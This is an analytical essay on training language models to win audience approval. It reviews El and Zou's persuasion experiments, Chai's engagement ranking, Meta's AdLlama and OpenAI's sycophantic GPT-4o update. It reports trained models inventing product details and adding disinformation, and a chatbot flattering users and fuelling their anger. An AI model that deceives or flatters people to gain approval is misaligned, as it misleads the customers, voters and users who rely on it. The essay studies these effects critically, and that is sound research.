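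The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, discards the less popular version and trains the model to reproduce the other. If $a$ is the item and $m_y$ the winning text, training minimises

$$-\log \pi(m_y\,|\,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to a text. The other method, text feedback, adds a second term,

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log \pi(t_i\,|\,a,m_1,m_2),$$

so the model also learns to predict the thoughts $t_i$ of all twenty people about the two versions. Either method takes one or two hours on a single GPU.

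The simulated people see the two texts but not the product description, biography or article behind them, so they can't tell an invented detail from a true one. The description of one product, a sports watch case, didn't mention silicone. The untrained model's pitch contained no claim about the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch advertised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it advertised soft, flexible silicone.

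El and Zou measured such changes with detectors, which are yes-or-no questions that a larger model, GPT-4o, answers about every text. For sales, the question is whether the pitch involves an unfair or deceptive practice, in wording based on US consumer law. For "disinformation" in speeches and posts, it is whether the text contains any number that the source doesn't. A post that reports 80 deaths when the article reports at least 78 counts as disinformation. So does a text that adds a true number from elsewhere, but a lie without a number doesn't count. Two more detectors look for populist language in speeches and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in posts.

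### What the headline percentages measure

In their summary, El and Zou report a 6.3% rise in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are in percentage points and the harms are relative changes, so comparing them directly is misleading. The sales gain of 6.3 means simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the models were equal.

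| Setting | Gain over 50% | Model with this gain | Share of texts flagged | Model with this rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 points | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.28% to 2.60% | Llama, text feedback |
| Elections | 4.9 points | Llama, text feedback | 5.70% to 6.97% | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning |
| Social media | 7.5 points | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% to 4.79% | Qwen, text feedback |

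Only the social media pair describes a single trained model. The sales and election pairs each combine figures from different models. This exaggerates the harm for sales, where the Llama model that gained 6.3 points had only a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing, but not for elections, where the Llama model that gained 4.9 points had a 26.2% rise in disinformation.

The sales result is very weak. Out of 1,024 pitches, the number the detector flagged rose from about 23 to 27, averaged over three runs. In two of those runs it flagged 26 pitches from each model, so the whole rise comes from the other run.

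In elections, the number of flagged speeches rose from about 58 to 71, which could easily be due to chance if the speeches count as independent samples. The number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is far too much to be due to chance.

Even that result depends on the baseline. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The untrained Qwen model should write the same kind of posts in both experiments, because it has not yet learned from either audience, but the detector flagged 1.66% of its posts in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second. After text feedback, the share was 4.79% in both, a rise of 189% in the first experiment and 77% in the second.

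With the first audience, the share of flagged texts rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and detector. The exception was Llama's posts, in which invented numbers became up to 29% less common even though the posts got more likes. With the second audience, the gains in sales and votes were larger, but the harms were less consistent. Deceptive marketing rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell by about 6%.

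El and Zou checked each detector against their own labels on ten positive and ten negative texts. Four of the detectors agreed with the labels on 18 of the 20, and the detector for dangerous acts agreed on 16. Twenty texts are too few to measure how often a detector flags innocent ones. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest pitches, about ten of the 23 pitches flagged for the untrained Llama model were honest. A constant rate of false alarms wouldn't make the number of flagged texts rise after training, but training also changes a model's style, and a pushier style might cause more false alarms.

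Training a model to win a simulated audience's approval can make it invent more details, as it clearly did in Qwen's posts. But the effect varies a good deal with the model, the task and the audience, so the evidence as a whole supports a narrower claim than the headline figures alone would support.

### Selection or just more training?

El and Zou didn't train a comparison model on texts picked at random from each pair, so further training itself, rather than the audience's choices, may have made invented details more common. Qwen's sales pitches give some reason to suspect this. After rejection fine-tuning, the share flagged as deceptive rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but the model gained less than a tenth of a point with customers.

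A little algebra shows how much selection could do by itself. Let $q$ be the share of drafts that contain an invented detail, and $w$ the chance that such a draft beats one without. Among the drafts that survive, the share with an invented detail is

$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q)w.$$

If $q$ is 2% and $w$ is 50%, $q'$ is also 2%. If $w$ is 57%, $q'$ is about 2.27%, a relative rise of 14%. A slight preference among readers is therefore enough to produce a rise as large as the one reported for sales.

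But even if drafts with invented details always win, their share can't double. The share of Qwen's posts that were flagged nearly tripled, so copying the winning drafts can't explain the whole rise if the true base rate was 1.66%. Either the true rate was higher, as the second experiment suggests, or training did more than teach the model to copy winning drafts. For example, the model might have picked up a general habit of adding specifics.

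*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that where training for persuasion made models more persuasive, it tended to make them less accurate. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples raised the same models' accuracy by 4.89 percentage points, with no clear change in how persuasive they were. The goal of further training therefore seems to affect whether accuracy falls.

The same work suggests how this might happen. Persuasion training also led models to include more information in their answers, and a model that makes more claims has more chances to get one wrong. This would fit El and Zou's number detectors, because they can't flag a post that contains no numbers.

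Other studies disagree about how readily deception appears. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that misbehaviour can emerge without instructions to misbehave when reinforcement learning rewards persuasion alone, and that safeguards can reduce it. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear change in lying after 50 steps of reinforcement learning. The deception rate moved by only 2 points when the reward favoured the business. Training length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because El and Zou's simpler method took about 64 steps (1,024 examples in batches of 16), although the methods are not directly comparable.

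Persuasion doesn't have to involve lying. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model practised on a larger model that played the listener. It became significantly more persuasive, partly by including more information and expressing its confidence more carefully. Selection for persuasion can also favour these habits if the listener rewards them.

### From simulated buyers to real ones

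A simulated audience would matter less if real people had different tastes. El and Zou tested for such a difference by showing people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one from the untrained Llama model and one from the version that had gained 5.9 points with simulated customers. The 38 people who passed the attention checks made 925 choices and preferred the trained model's text in 520 of them (56.2%). This is 6.2 points above an even split, almost the same as the simulated gain.

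This is good evidence that a predicted response is enough to produce text that influences real people, at least in a survey. The result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.0002 implies, because the test treats 925 choices by 38 people as independent. The participants also spent no money, and El and Zou didn't ask them whether the descriptions seemed honest. They acknowledge that shoppers who can check a claim or return a product might punish an invented detail.

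### Chai's replies and Meta's advertisements

Companies were already choosing text for real users by predicting how they would respond. Chai runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how Chai's chatbot wrote four replies to each message. A smaller network scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring reply.

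The network learned from past conversations, which the engineers labelled automatically, without anyone judging whether a reply was true, kind or sensible. In one scheme, the last two replies before a user left counted as failures and the earlier ones as successes. In another, a reply counted as a failure if the user pressed the button for a different one.

Irvine and colleagues tested three such networks for 30 days, on groups of about 10,000 new users each. The table gives changes relative to the same chatbot without a scoring network.

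| What the network predicted | Length of conversations | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The choice of response made a large difference. The network that was best at prolonging conversations was the worst at bringing people back. Irvine and colleagues also measured how often users asked for another reply and the star ratings they gave, but not honesty or whether the extra conversation was good for anyone. Some users may just have enjoyed better stories. The underlying chatbot was trained on novels because ordinary conversation data made it dull.

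Meta used a predicted response to train the writer itself. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a model that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. They began with about 7 million pairs of human-written advertisements that differed only in their main text, and recorded which of each pair had the higher click rate. A scoring network then learned to assign each text a number $r$ so that the chance of the first text winning was

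$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

If two texts score 1.2 and 0.8, for example, the first should win about 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trained AdLlama to write high-scoring texts, with penalties for length and for differing too much from the original model.

All these clicks came from a frozen log, but the evaluator is still world-scoped, like the click predictor in the discussion of Go networks. Unlike the log of hotel bookings, Meta's log can't score a new candidate directly. It has no clicks for a new advertisement, so the network has to predict them.

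On pairs it had not seen, the network picked the more successful text only about 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Even so, in a ten-week test in 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers, those given AdLlama had a click rate 6.7% higher (about 3.3% rather than 3.1%) than those whose suggestions came from a model trained to imitate good advertisements. The reported standard error is consistent with a true gain of about 1% to 13%.

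Training against the network for too long produced irrelevant or repetitive text, which the engineers caught with a second scoring network and some human ratings. They did not report whether the advertisements were accurate. The limitations they discuss include creativity, tone and the variety of advertisements on the platform, but not accuracy. An advertiser had to select each text before it ran and could edit it first. This offers some protection against inaccurate text, but advertisers also profit from clicks.

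The Chai and Meta studies both show that selecting text by the response it is predicted to get can change what real people do, but neither establishes whether its system became less honest in the process.

### A chatbot that pleased too much

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to restore the previous version on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

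OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often marks a mistake. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment.

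Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but most of the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update in a live test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to follow the users' response and release the update, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had already used user approval as a reward during training, so the live test was unlikely to correct a bias in that reward.

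OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when live results look good. Both measures give weight to something other than users' approval. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may reduce flattery, but it has the same drawback as a longer live test of a recommender, because any change in users' habits has more time to affect the score.

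### A goal anyone can read

"More sales" and "more votes" are as easy to understand as "count the clicks". The whole scoring rule in El and Zou's experiment is to keep the text that most of the twenty people choose. A person who read that rule would learn nothing about silicone watch cases. The harm came from what the audience happened to like and couldn't check.

The rule is only partly legible, though, because it relies on GPT-4o-mini, and nobody can read how that network chooses. Text feedback made up for some of this, since each simulated customer explained its choice in plain English. Yet the explanations did not make the trained models more honest. Averaged over all the detectors, the two methods had broadly similar effects on harm, and Qwen's largest rise in harm came with text feedback. A person who read the explanations might have noticed customers praising details that the product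 description lacked. But El and Zou used the explanations only as training material, so the experiment didn't test how much a careful reader would have helped.

Instructions in the writer's prompt didn't prevent the effect either. El and Zou told the sales model to stay faithful to the description, the campaign model to the biography, and the social media model to the facts. These instructions probably kept invented details rare in the first drafts. But the score didn't account for them, so training reinforced drafts that broke them and still won.

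Legibility makes a task easier to refuse. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign speeches through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job under its rules on election content. It accepted the sales and social media jobs, though the same method carries similar risks there.

A more direct remedy would be to change the score. A checker could compare each draft with its source and reject any that adds a fact, however many customers like it. This artifact-scoped check would have stopped the silicone claim, but it would do less about tone. In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained models wrote speeches accusing the "radical progressive left" of assaulting the Constitution, while the untrained model merely called the candidate a defender of it. A fact-checker might pass both speeches, and the audience's votes would still decide between them.
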